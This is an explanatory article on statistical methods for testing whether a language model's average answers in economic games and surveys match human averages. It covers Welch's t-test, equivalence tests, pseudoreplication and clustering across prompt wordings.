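# Statistical tests of whether a model's average choices match human averages

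## What is compared, and the statistics needed to compare it

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes replies to the text a user gives it. Since about 2022, researchers have been giving these models the questions, games and dilemmas that psychologists and economists give people, and comparing the answers. Often they compare the average of the human answers with the average of the model's answers. The two are almost never identical, so researchers have to decide whether the gap reflects a real difference or only chance in who took part, and whether it is big enough to matter.

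Researchers make this comparison partly because human participants are slow and expensive to recruit, and a model that answers as they do could stand in for them. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) proposed Turing Experiments, in which a model simulates a whole sample of participants and researchers check the results against a human study. In three of the paper's four experiments, recent models reproduced the known human finding. In the fourth, unlike a crowd of people, most of the simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to obscure questions such as the melting point of aluminium.

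*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers usually substitute a model for people. They collect human answers in some settings, show that the model's answers come close, and then use the model alone in related settings where they have no human answers. If they wrongly judge the model's answers close enough, the error affects all the later results. Such a mistake is a real possibility, since *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026, for the Pew Research Center) found that "digital twins", models prompted with information about particular people, estimated public opinion poorly, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

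Other researchers study the model for its own sake, to learn whether it shares, cooperates or takes risks as people do. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) has models divide pots of $5 to $15 with another player and records the average gift. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) compares model answers to a trolley dilemma with those of bilingual students. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both chose to flip the switch, as did 34% of the students. A percentage like this is also an average, of answers scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. For strategic games alone, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) counts fifteen studies that compare models with people directly. Each reports at least one divergence statistic, but readers can rarely determine the size of the divergence from the published text.

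Comparing averages is one of many ways to check a model against people. Hullman and colleagues categorize these methods, drawing largely on a sample of 53 studies. Some researchers check whether an experimental effect has the same direction and significance in the model as in people, or correlate the sizes of many effects. Others test how well the model predicts individual answers, or whether judges can tell its answers from human ones. Others compare the model with economic theory, ask experts whether its output looks plausible, or relate its internal activity to brain scans. Comparison of averages is not a separate category, but it appears throughout the appendix, for instance in studies of mean offers in bargaining games and mean ratings in political surveys. According to several of those entries, the studies emphasized matching patterns over formal testing. Different checks can also disagree.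 In two large collections of experiments, model and human effect sizes correlated at roughly 0.85 and 0.5, but the models overestimated how big the effects were.

### An invented example

Suppose 144 people each receive 100 points and decide how many to give to a stranger, who has no say. Economists call this the dictator game. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) traces it to work by Kahneman and colleagues in 1986 and explains that the game is useful because the recipient cannot retaliate, so fear of retaliation cannot explain a generous split.

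A model then gets the same instructions 100 times, each time in a fresh session so that it has no record of its earlier answers. A *scenario* is a situation put in the same form to people and to a model, and a *run* is one answer from the model in a fresh session, so the example has one scenario and 100 runs. Real prompts are similar. For example, *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) tells a model to allocate $100 between itself and another player and to reply with only a whole number.

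All the results below are fictitious.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 144 | 100 |
| Average points given | 30 | 33 |
| Standard deviation | 24 | 10 |
| Standard error | 2 | 1 |

The *gap* is the model's average minus the human average, here 33 − 30 = 3 points. The model appears slightly more generous.

### Spread and standard error

The average is the sum of the answers divided by their number. It doesn't show how much the answers vary, which the *standard deviation* (SD) measures. The SD is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average (exactly, the square root of the average squared distance). An SD of 24 among the people means that they disagree a lot, with some keeping everything and others giving half or more. The model's answers vary less from run to run, with an SD of 10. Real data often show the same pattern, and Hullman and colleagues cite several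 studies in which model answers varied less than human ones.

Had a different 144 people turned up, their average might have been 28, or 31.5. The true human average is the one a researcher would get by asking everyone in the population, and the true model average is what an endless series of runs would give. The *standard error* (SE) is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that comes from sampling alone. For an average it follows from the SD and the number of answers, n:

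SE = SD / √n

So the human standard error is 24 / √144 = 24 / 12 = 2 points, and the model's is 10 / √100 = 1 point. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, shows why the formula can be trusted. For a blood sugar study of 36 people with an SD of 30, the formula gives 30 / 6 = 5. He then imagines repeating the study 10,000 times, and the standard deviation of the resulting averages is 5.01.

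The SD and the standard error are easy to confuse. The SD measures how much people differ from one another, so recruiting more people does not tend to reduce it. The standard error measures how precisely the study estimates an average. It shrinks as the sample grows, but only with the square root of the sample size, so cutting the human standard error from 2 to 1 would take 576 people instead of 144.

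The gap has a standard error too, since both averages could have come out differently. When the two samples are independent, their squared standard errors add:

SE of the gap = √(2² + 1²) = √5 ≈ 2.24 points

The gap of 3 points is therefore about 1.34 standard errors away from zero.

### Testing the gap

A statistical test assesses whether the data justify rejecting a starting assumption, called the *null hypothesis*. In an ordinary *test of difference*, the null hypothesis is that the two true averages are equal. The usual choice for comparing two averages is Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads.

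The test produces a *p-value*, which is the probability of a gap at least as far from zero as the observed one, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions of the test were true. In the example it is about 0.18. If people and the model gave the same on average, about 18 in 100 such studies would still show a gap of 3 points or more in either direction.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misreadings of these statistics. The first is to take the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. It can't be that probability, because its calculation assumes the null hypothesis. A p-value of 0.18, for example, does not mean there is an 18% chance that the model and people are equally generous. Greenland and colleagues also stress that the calculation depends on other assumptions.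 A p-value can be small because the averages differ, because something went wrong in the sampling, or because the researcher ran several analyses and reported the most striking one.

Before they see the data, researchers choose a *significance threshold*, called alpha, which by convention is usually 0.05. If the p-value is below alpha, they reject the null hypothesis and call the difference "statistically significant". Here the p-value is 0.18, so they would not reject the null hypothesis. With these standard errors, the gap would have to be at least about 4.4 points for them to reject it.

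A test can result in two kinds of error. A type I error, or false rejection, is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. For example, people and the model might both truly average 31, but an unlucky draw of participants produces a gap of 5 points, and the researcher rejects the null hypothesis. Alpha is the rate of type I errors that the test allows. It is a long-run rate over repeated samples and does not apply to any single result (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*). A type II error is failing to reject the null hypothesis when the true averages differ.

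The probability of a type II error depends on the size of the true gap, which is unknown. Researchers therefore pick a gap they would not want to miss and calculate the *power* of the test, the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis if the true gap has that size. For a true gap of 5 points, the study in the example has a power of about 60%. If a model really gave 5 points more than people, the difference would therefore be non-significant in about four out of ten studies like this one. For a true gap of 8 points, the power is over 90%.

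A *confidence interval* is usually more informative than a significant-or-not result. The 95% interval extends about 1.97 standard errors to either side of the estimate. In the example it is 3 ± 4.4 points, or −1.4 to 7.4. It can be read as the range of true gaps that a test at the 0.05 threshold would not reject. That range includes zero, which agrees with the p-value of 0.18, but it also includes gaps of 5 and 7 points.

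The 95% describes how often the method succeeds over many studies. If researchers ran very many studies and all the assumptions held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. Greenland and colleagues reject the common reading that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. Such misreadings are common. In one survey that Lytsy and colleagues review, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and only about 2% recognised all six as false. For most practical purposes, readers can treat the interval as the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data.

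### Three different claims

With these terms in hand it is possible to separate three conclusions that a study of this sort might report:

- The averages differ.
- The study found no difference between the averages.
- The averages match within a stated margin.

To support the first claim, a test of difference has to reject the null hypothesis. In the example it does not, so the evidence does not justify claiming that the model is more generous than people. Even when the claim is justified, it does not establish how much the averages differ, because a large enough study can detect a gap as small as half a point.

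The example supports the second claim, but that claim is more about the study than about the model. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes two situations that produce it. There may be no difference worth caring about, or there may be one that the study could not detect because it had too few participants or too much variation among them. We cannot tell from the p-value alone which situation applies.

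Only the third claim is a claim of a match, and only it needs an *equivalence margin*, the largest gap that would still count as a match, chosen before anyone sees the data. The margin might be 5 points on a 100-point scale, for example. The null hypothesis of an *equivalence test* is that the averages differ by at least the margin, so claiming a match requires enough evidence to reject that hypothesis. The standard procedure is called TOST, for two one-sided tests. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) requires an equivalence test on experimental effects before it accepts a model as a measuring instrument. Its typical margin for answers on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.01, equivalent to 1 point on a 100-point scale.

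The first and third claims can both be true. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes four possible outcomes of running both kinds of test: the data can establish a difference, equivalence, both, or neither (an undetermined result). Both are established when a real gap is measured precisely enough to show that it is too small to matter. With a margin of 5 points, the invented study's result is undetermined, because its data are compatible with no gap and also with a gap of 7 points.

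Researchers often infer the third claim from the second. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 psychology articles that mentioned a non-significant result. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treat the result as showing that there is no effect, and that only 4% to 8% raise the possibility that the study missed a real effect. Anyone who hopes to use a model in place of people has an extra motive to make this mistake, because they want to find no significant difference. In research on Australian students that Lytsy and colleagues describe, 39% read a non-significant result as "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

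## The t-test between a model's average and a human average

The p-value of 0.18 and the interval from −1.4 to 7.4 points in the invented dictator game come from Welch's t-test. The test needs only six numbers (the average, standard deviation and number of answers for the model and for people), so a reader can redo it by hand.

### Welch's test step by step

Let m be the number of model runs and h the number of people. The calculation starts with the squared standard error of each average:

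a = (model SD)² / m = 10² / 100 = 1

b = (human SD)² / h = 24² / 144 = 4

The test statistic, t, is the gap divided by its standard error:

t = gap / √(a + b) = 3 / √5 ≈ 1.34

If researchers knew the true SDs, they could compare this number with the normal bell curve. They only have estimates, though, and an SD that happens to come out too small makes t too large. The t-distribution allows for this with slightly fatter tails than the bell curve. How much fatter depends on the *degrees of freedom* (df), which roughly measure how much data the estimated standard error rests on. Welch's formula for them is:

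df = (a + b)² / (a² / (m − 1) + b² / (h − 1)) = 25 / (1/99 + 16/143) ≈ 205

With 205 degrees of freedom, t falls between −1.97 and 1.97 in 95% of studies if the true averages are equal. A value of 1.34 is well inside that range, so the p-value is high, at 0.18. The same 1.97 is used to calculate the width of the confidence interval.

### Why Welch's test suits this comparison

The older and better-known version, Student's t-test, assumes that both groups have the same true spread and merges the two SDs into one. That assumption rarely holds between people and a model. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured the spread of choices in five economic decisions as a fraction of the answer scale. It averaged 0.231 for people and was 0.218, 0.110, 0.054 and 0.030 for the four models.

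*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023) points out that the human spread comes from differences between people, while the model's spread comes from asking one model the same thing repeatedly. The model's spread may be closer to what a single person would show if asked again and again.

In the invented example, the wrong assumption does little harm. Student's test gives a standard error of 2.54 for the gap instead of 2.24, which leads to a p-value of 0.24 and makes the test a bit too cautious. But if only 36 people had played, with the same SD of 24, their standard error would be 4 points and the standard error of the gap would be 4.12. Student's test would give 2.91 for the gap, because the 100 runs, which vary less than the people, dominate the merged SD. If the true averages were equal, the test would then reject the null hypothesis about one time in six instead of one in twenty.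 Runs cost less than participants, so a researcher can easily end up with many runs and few participants.

In *Why Psychologists Should by Default Use Welch's t-test Instead of Student's t-test*, Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017) recommend Welch's test as the default. They argue that equal spreads are rare in psychology and that Welch's test loses little when the spreads are equal. They also advise against choosing a t-test by first testing whether the spreads differ, since this often leads to the wrong choice.

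de Winter (2025), in *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test instead of Student's t-test*, confirms that Welch's test works well for bell-shaped data but finds that it produces too many false rejections when the data are skewed and the samples differ in size. Curtis, in *Default t test in R is Welch's test, not Student's*, warns that the default t-test in the statistics program R can produce extremely low p-values for this reason. For example, in a game where most people give little and a few give a lot, a small sample that happens to miss the generous few has too low an average and too small an SD, so the gap between the averages looks both bigger and more certain than it is.

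This is a real concern for small human samples, but I don't think it favours Student's test here, as the case of 36 people shows.

 The remedy for skewed answers is more participants, or one of the methods for raw answers described below.

De Winter also suggests comparing whole distributions instead of averages, with tests such as Anderson–Darling. That makes sense when any difference matters. But the spread of a model's choices almost always differs from the spread of people's choices, so such a test would usually reject the null hypothesis even if the averages were identical.

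### Working from published numbers

Welch's test needs only averages, SDs and sample sizes, so researchers can compare a new model with a human study even if they don't have its raw data. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) took this approach in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* to compare models with people on who should receive a scarce kidney, calculating the human confidence intervals from the SDs in the original publication.

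Papers often report a standard error where a reader expects an SD. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of the sample size gives the SD, which for the people in the example is 2 × √144 = 24. Mistaking the standard error of 2 for the SD would reduce the human part of the uncertainty to almost nothing and raise t from 1.34 to 2.96. If a paper gives only a 95% confidence interval, dividing its width by 4 gives the approximate standard error. The interval for the people in the example runs from about 26 to 34, so the standard error is about 8 / 4 = 2.

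Published SDs are not always enough to run a t-test. In the kidney study, the same participants judged several versions of the scenario, so Hosseini and colleagues caution that their intervals are not directly comparable with the original significance tests. A reader can still apply Welch's formula to one version at a time, but testing an average over several versions also requires the correlations between participants' answers to those versions, which a table of SDs does not include.

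### Treating the human average as a constant

A researcher who finds "people gave 30 points on average" in an old paper may be tempted to test whether the model's average differs from 30. This is a one-sample t-test, and it uses only the model's standard error:

t = (33 − 30) / 1 = 3.0

With 99 degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.003, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 1 to 5 points. The data are the same as before, but the result has gone from clearly non-significant to strongly significant.

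The one-sample test goes wrong because it treats the human average of 30 as exact, although it is an estimate from 144 people with a standard error of 2 points. The squared standard error of the gap should be 4 + 1 = 5, but the test includes only the model's contribution of 1. If people and the model truly gave the same on average, this procedure would still declare a difference in about 37% of such studies, instead of the 5% the researcher set as alpha.

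More runs make the error worse. With 10,000 runs, the model's standard error falls to 0.1, and any gap above about 0.2 points is significant in the one-sample test. The average of 144 people is seldom that close to the true human average, so the test would give a significant result about 92% of the time even if the model's true average equaled the human one.

A one-sample test is valid when the comparison value is a fixed number, not an estimate from a sample. For example, researchers might test whether a model gives half the pot (50 points), or whether it gives the 0 points that would maximise its own payoff.

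It is also defensible when the human sample is so large that its standard error hardly matters. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026)

 compares models with 603,322 people who answered a personality questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5. Even if their scores had an SD of a full point, the standard error of the human average would be about 0.001. One-sample and two-sample tests would then give practically the same answer. Such precision applies only to the kind of people who fill in that questionnaire, however, and a huge sample can still be unrepresentative.

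For each trait, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* divides the gap between the model's average and the human average by the human SD and labels the result z. This z measures the size of the gap but not how certain it is, unlike a test statistic, which divides the gap by a standard error. In the dictator game, z would be 3 / 24 = 0.125, so the model's average is an eighth of a human SD above the human average.

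If a researcher cares only about the 144 people who took part, their average is known, and the p-value of 0.003 is appropriate for testing whether the model's long-run average differs from it. But most studies draw conclusions about people in general, so their tests need to include the human sampling error.

### Yes/no answers, ratings and bounded scales

Gifts in the dictator game can't go below 0 or above 100, ratings come in whole steps, and many scenarios allow only yes or no, so none of these answers follow a bell curve. The t-test can still work because, by the central limit theorem, the average of many independent answers varies from sample to sample in roughly a bell curve for almost any distribution of answers. The number of answers needed depends on that distribution.

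In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how well the normal approximation works for model accuracy on small benchmarks, where each answer is right or wrong. They simulated tens of thousands of datasets with known true success rates and checked how often the usual 95% interval contained the true rate. With 100 answers, it did only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer answers, less often. Yes/no choices by people have the same mathematical form, so the same problem applies to them.

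The problem is most obvious near 0% and 100%. Suppose that 36 of the 144 people in the example gave nothing, which is 25%, and that none of the model's 100 runs did. The usual standard error of a percentage is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the observed share. This gives 3.6 percentage points for people and zero for the model, even though 100 runs aren't enough to establish that the model always gives something.

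Bowyer and colleagues recommend two better intervals for a single percentage. The Wilson interval contains every true rate compatible with the observed share, with the standard error calculated from that true rate. For 0 out of 100, it runs from 0% to 3.7%. The Bayesian interval assumes that all rates from 0% to 100% are equally likely before updating on the answers. Its upper limit for the same data is 3.6%.

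Researchers can compare two percentages with Fisher's exact test. In the example, 36 of the 244 answers are zeros, and all 36 came from people. If people and the model were equally likely to give nothing, the chance of this would be below one in a hundred million. So the shares who give nothing clearly differ, even though the average gifts do not differ significantly. Fisher's test is valid in small samples, but its p-values tend to be too large, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian intervals for the difference between the percentages.

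The choice of method matters less as samples grow. Here, combining the two Wilson intervals gives an interval for the difference of about 18 to 33 percentage points, and Welch's test on answers scored 0 and 1 gives about 18 to 32. With a dozen people, the two methods could give very different intervals.

Hosseini and colleagues asked whether patients were responsible for their harmful behaviour, on a scale from "definitely no" (1) to "definitely yes" (5). People averaged 4.42 and the models 4.43. Averaging these ratings assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. A researcher who accepts that assumption can still use Welch's test, but averages so close to the top of the scale usually mean skewed answers, which need more care in small samples.

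### Models that always give the same answer

Some models show no variation. In the study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o gave exactly $50 of $100 in every run of the dictator game. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) had models repeat a study in which people estimated how likely it was that a man or a woman who had performed surgery was the doctor. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the questions in one order, all 210 of its final estimates were 100%.

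Welch's test still works if only one side is constant. Suppose the model in the example had given 33 points in all 100 runs. Then a = 0, the standard error of the gap is 2, t is 3 / 2 = 1.5 with 143 degrees of freedom, and p is about 0.14. This is in effect a one-sample test of the people against the fixed number 33, which is valid. The mistaken test of the model against a fixed 30 would divide by zero, making any gap look infinitely significant.

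An SD of zero does not prove that the model would never answer differently. By the Wilson interval, 100 identical runs are compatible with a different answer in up to 3.7% of runs. At that rate, the model's true average would be about 35.5 if all the other answers were 100 points and about 31.8 if they were all 0. Researchers can report these limits alongside the test, but the limits assume that the runs are independent, which they may not be.

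### Permutation tests, the bootstrap and rank tests

Researchers who have all the individual answers can use a *permutation test*, which doesn't rely on the t-distribution. They pool the 244 answers, randomly relabel 144 as human and 100 as model, and calculate the gap between the two averages. They repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one.

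The null hypothesis of the permutation test is that people and the model have the same distribution of answers, not just the same average. Shuffling also mixes the two spreads, so the test shares the weakness of Student's test. In the example, both tests would give a p-value of about 0.24, and with 36 people the permutation test would also reject too often when the averages are equal. Calculating Welch's t in each shuffle, instead of the raw gap, largely fixes this in reasonably large samples.

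The *bootstrap* resamples each group separately. A computer draws 144 answers at random from the human answers, putting each one back before the next draw, and draws 100 from the model's runs in the same way. It records the gap between the two averages and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of those gaps form the interval, which in the example would be close to Welch's. But the bootstrap can only reuse values already in the sample, so if no run gave zero points, no resample of the runs will contain a zero. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals also missed the true value too often in small samples.

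Many researchers use the *Mann-Whitney test* when their data look unsuitable for a t-test. Vitali and Banaji had planned t-tests but switched to this and a related rank test because the model answers were constant or heavily skewed. They also ran the planned t-tests and reached the same conclusions.

The Mann-Whitney test compares every run with every person and calculates the share of pairs in which the run's answer is higher, counting ties as half. If the two distributions are the same, the expected share is 50%. The test is useful for ratings because it uses only the order of the answers. But it does not test averages, so it can detect a difference when a test of averages does not, or miss one that such a test detects.

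Suppose 96 of the 144 people give 15 points and 48 give 60, while a model always gives 30. Both averages are 30, but two thirds of the people give less than the model, and the Mann-Whitney test rejects its null hypothesis with a p-value far below 0.001. Now suppose half the people give 0 and half give 60, while the model always gives 50. The averages differ by 20 points, but exactly half of the people give less than the model, so the test does not reject its null hypothesis. A researcher making a claim about averages should therefore report Welch's test or a bootstrap interval, and add the Mann-Whitney test only as a separate result.

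### Four models in five economic decisions

Wang and colleagues provide a good example of these tests in use. They gave four models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, five decisions from four games. Besides the dictator game, these were:

- the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $100 and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing (the models played both roles)
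- a public goods game, in which each of four players decides how much of $20 to put into a common pot that pays every player half of the total
- a bomb risk game, in which a player earns money for each of up to 100 boxes opened but loses everything if one contains a bomb.

Wang and colleagues had each model make each decision until they had 100 valid answers. They used the default settings, assigned no persona and let the models name any amount. The human answers came from Mei and colleagues' data on 88,595 players, mostly college and high school students, on a classroom platform for economics experiments. Wang and colleagues compared the averages with two-sample t-tests and corrected the p-values for running 20 tests.

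The table shows where a model's average was significantly higher or lower than the human average. A dash means no significant difference was reported.

| Decision | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift in the dictator game | higher | higher | – | higher |
| Offer in the ultimatum game | – | – | – | higher |
| Lowest offer accepted | lower | – | lower | lower |
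| Contribution to the common pot | – | higher | – | lower |
| Boxes opened | lower | higher | lower | higher |

The averages differ in 13 of the 20 comparisons. GPT-4o and Llama took less risk than people, while DeepSeek and Qwen took more. Qwen differed from people in all five decisions and Llama in only two. But Llama's answers varied the most, which makes a gap of a given size harder to detect, so finding fewer differences is not evidence that Llama resembles people more closely.

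With so many players, the human averages are very precise. If 10,000 people played a game and their answers had an SD of 24, the standard error would be only 0.24 points. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty then comes from the models' answers, and some models' answers hardly varied. GPT-4o, for example, accepted an offer of $1 in all 100 runs. Even a small gap can therefore be statistically significant, so "higher" in the table could mean a large difference or a modest one.

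Wang and colleagues also ran a check that Mei and colleagues had devised. It draws one answer from the model and one from a person and determines which is more common among people. GPT-4o passed in every game, despite the three significant differences in its averages. The two results are compatible because, as Mei and colleagues note, a model that always makes the most common human choice can never lose this comparison, and the most common choice can be far from the average.

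The models' answers also changed significantly in 55% of the comparisons when they had to pick from a list of amounts instead of naming one. A gap between a model and people could therefore come from a difference in answer format. In a trial registration with the same title, Gai (2026) plans to test whether the format affects people too, with 100 American participants for each format in the same five decisions. With an SD of 24, an average from 100 people has a standard error of 2.4 points, ten times that of an average from 10,000. Anyone who compares a model with these new averages will need to include that uncertainty.

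## What counts as an independent observation of a model

The effect of the answer format in Wang and colleagues' study shows that 100 runs can measure a model's average under one prompt quite precisely and still be a poor guide to its average under a slightly different prompt. A researcher has to decide what the runs are a sample of before entering their number in Welch's formula.

In the invented dictator game, all 100 runs use the same model version, wording and settings. The standard error of 1 point is correct for the claim that this model gives 33 points on average when asked in these words, but too small for the claim that it gives 33 points on average in the dictator game however the instructions are worded. Other wordings may produce different averages, and the 100 runs don't show how much those averages differ.

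*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, accepts that runs in fresh sessions may be independent draws from one model's answers. But they are not independent in the way different people's answers are, because they all come from the same network with the same training. Each of the 144 people has their own history and reading of the instructions, which is why their average is evidence about people who did not take part.

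Small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's answers. The review describes work by Oh and Demberg in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. Versions of a model also differ. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4's performance on several benchmarks shifted substantially between its March and June 2023 versions.

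### Pseudoreplication

Biologists have long had the same problem with animals. It is called *pseudoreplication*, and it means treating repeated measurements as independent observations, which makes the sample look bigger than it is. Lazic (2010) explains in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* that measuring ten unrelated people gives ten pieces of information about a population's average height, while measuring one person ten times gives only one.

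Lazic also gives an example of two rats, drawn from a population with a true average of 50 and measured ten times each. A t-test on all 20 measurements rejects the true average of 50 (p = 0.00000027), while a t-test on the two rats' averages does not (p = 0.287). A better estimate of the population average requires more rats, because further measurements of these two would only improve the estimates for them.

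The mistake is common. Lazic found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36% that gave too little information to be sure. According to *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* (Lazic, Mellor and colleagues, 2020), more than half of published experiments in some fields have this problem.

Whether repeated measurements are a problem depends on the claim. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* makes this point about mice: ignoring the similarity between measurements of one mouse can produce extra false rejections if the researcher wants to learn about more than that mouse. For a language model, there are at least three possible claims:

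| The claim is about | One independent observation is |
|---|---|
| This model with this exact wording | One run |
| This model, however the question is worded | One wording |
| Language models in general | One model |

A study that runs one model 100 times with one wording has 100 observations of how that model responds to that wording, but only one observation for a claim about the model across wordings or about models in general.

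### Units and clusters

Lin's workflow distinguishes three units that researchers often treat as one. The *unit of observation* is a model's answer to one question within one session. The *experimental unit*, or cluster, is the smallest unit the researcher samples or manipulates independently. Depending on the design, it could be a run, a wording or a whole model. The *unit of analysis* is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion. If a researcher runs each of several models 20 times and averages each model's answers, the unit of analysis is the model, even though there are 20 observations of each.

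Answers can cluster in three ways, according to Lin:

- Within a model: repeated answers from one model resemble one another more than answers from different models do.
- Within a combination of model and condition: if a study varies the stakes of a game, for instance, one model's answers at high stakes form one cluster and its answers at low stakes another.
- Within an item: several questions about the same scenario or passage tend to produce related answers.

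A study can have all three at once. Asking many questions in one session adds further dependence, because the model's earlier answers are part of the text it responds to. Lin compares this to a psychology experiment in which one participant reads 40 sentences, which yields 40 observations from only one participant.

### The design effect

Suppose the researcher in the example writes 10 wordings of the instructions and runs each 10 times. The 100 answers again have an average of 33 and an SD of 10. How many independent observations do they count as if the claim is about the model's average across wordings in general?

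Each answer is the sum of the model's overall average, a shift shared by all runs with the same wording, and a leftover that varies from run to run. Let B be the variance (squared SD) of the shifts between wordings and W the variance of the leftovers within a wording. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variance that comes from the wordings:

ρ = B / (B + W)

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between wordings. It is 0 if the wording makes no difference and 1 if all runs with the same wording give the same answer. Suppose it is 0.5 and the standard deviation of the answers is 10. The total variance is then 10² = 100, so the variance between wordings (B) and the variance within a wording (W) are both 50.

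With J wordings and k runs of each, the leftovers average out over all Jk runs. The shifts average out only over the J wordings, because running a wording again repeats the same shift. The squared standard error of the model's average is therefore:

B / J + W / (Jk) = (kB + W) / (Jk)

If all the runs were independent, it would be (B + W) / (Jk). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering increases the squared standard error:

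design effect = (kB + W) / (B + W) = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

In the example it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The model's squared standard error rises from 1 to 5.5, and the 100 runs are worth only 100 / 5.5 ≈ 18 independent ones. The human part stays at 4, so the test statistic becomes:

t = 3 / √(5.5 + 4) ≈ 0.97

Accounting for the clustering lowers the test statistic from 1.34 and raises the p-value from 0.18 to about 0.34. The 95% interval for the gap widens from (−1.4, 7.4) to (−3.3, 9.3) points. If the true averages were equal, a researcher who ignored the clustering would reject the null hypothesis in about 15% of such studies instead of 5%.

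Spreading the same 100 runs over more wordings helps a lot:

| Wordings | Runs of each | Design effect | Effective sample | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1.34 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.5 | 67 | 1.28 |
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 33 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.5 | 18 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 20 | 10.5 | 10 | 0.79 |

Adding runs to the same 10 wordings hardly helps. However many runs each wording gets, the squared standard error cannot fall below B / J = 5, and the effective sample size cannot exceed J / ρ = 20.

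If the claim is only about these 10 wordings, ignoring the clusters makes the standard error too large rather than too small. Differences between wordings no longer add sampling error, so the squared standard error is only W / (Jk) = 0.5, and t is 1.41. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found both errors in real data. They ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. Intervals that treated all the runs as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those 99.

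### How large the correlation is in practice

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and real values vary widely. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, runs on the same problem had correlations between 0.59 and 0.95. About 80% of the time, a model either solved a problem on all five runs or failed on all five. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations from 0.50 to 0.93 when models repeatedly judged the same items. At those correlations, ten judgments of an item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

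These figures describe runs that share a question, though, and answers may differ much less between wordings of one question than between different questions. In *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for counting the brands that models recommend, the correlation between single runs was 0.84 across combinations of model and question. For five wordings of one question put to Google's Gemini, the reported reliability implies a correlation of only about 0.07, with an interval from 0 to about 0.18. At 0.07, the design effect for 10 runs per wording would be about 1.6 instead of 5.5. Researchers therefore need to estimate the correlation for their own prompts, and five wordings are too few to do it well.

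*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) is at the other extreme. In this benchmark, 20 models choose between two defensible actions in about 225 scenarios. The models answered each scenario 30 or 50 times at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model nearly always choose its most probable words. Repeated answers to the same scenario hardly varied, with a median correlation of 0.985. Each model gave between 6,338 and 11,200 usable responses, but these were equivalent to only 214 to 296 independent ones, roughly the number of scenarios.

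Didenko and colleagues tested whether 11 models answered differently in Russian than in English on two value scales, making 22 comparisons. After a correction for multiple tests, 11 of the differences remained significant when they counted every response as an observation, but none did when they counted each scenario once and treated the scenarios as a sample of possible scenarios.

### Averaging, clustered errors and multilevel models

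The simplest remedy is to average the runs within each wording and analyse the averages. In the example, that leaves ten averages with an SD of about 7.4, so the standard error is 7.4 / √10 ≈ 2.35, the square root of 5.5. The researcher doesn't need to know the correlation, because the spread of the ten averages reflects it. Welch's test then works as usual, with 10 as the model's sample size instead of 100.

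If every wording has the same number of runs, averaging the runs for each wording is mathematically equivalent to more complex methods for estimating an overall average, Lin notes, even though it turns 100 answers into ten.

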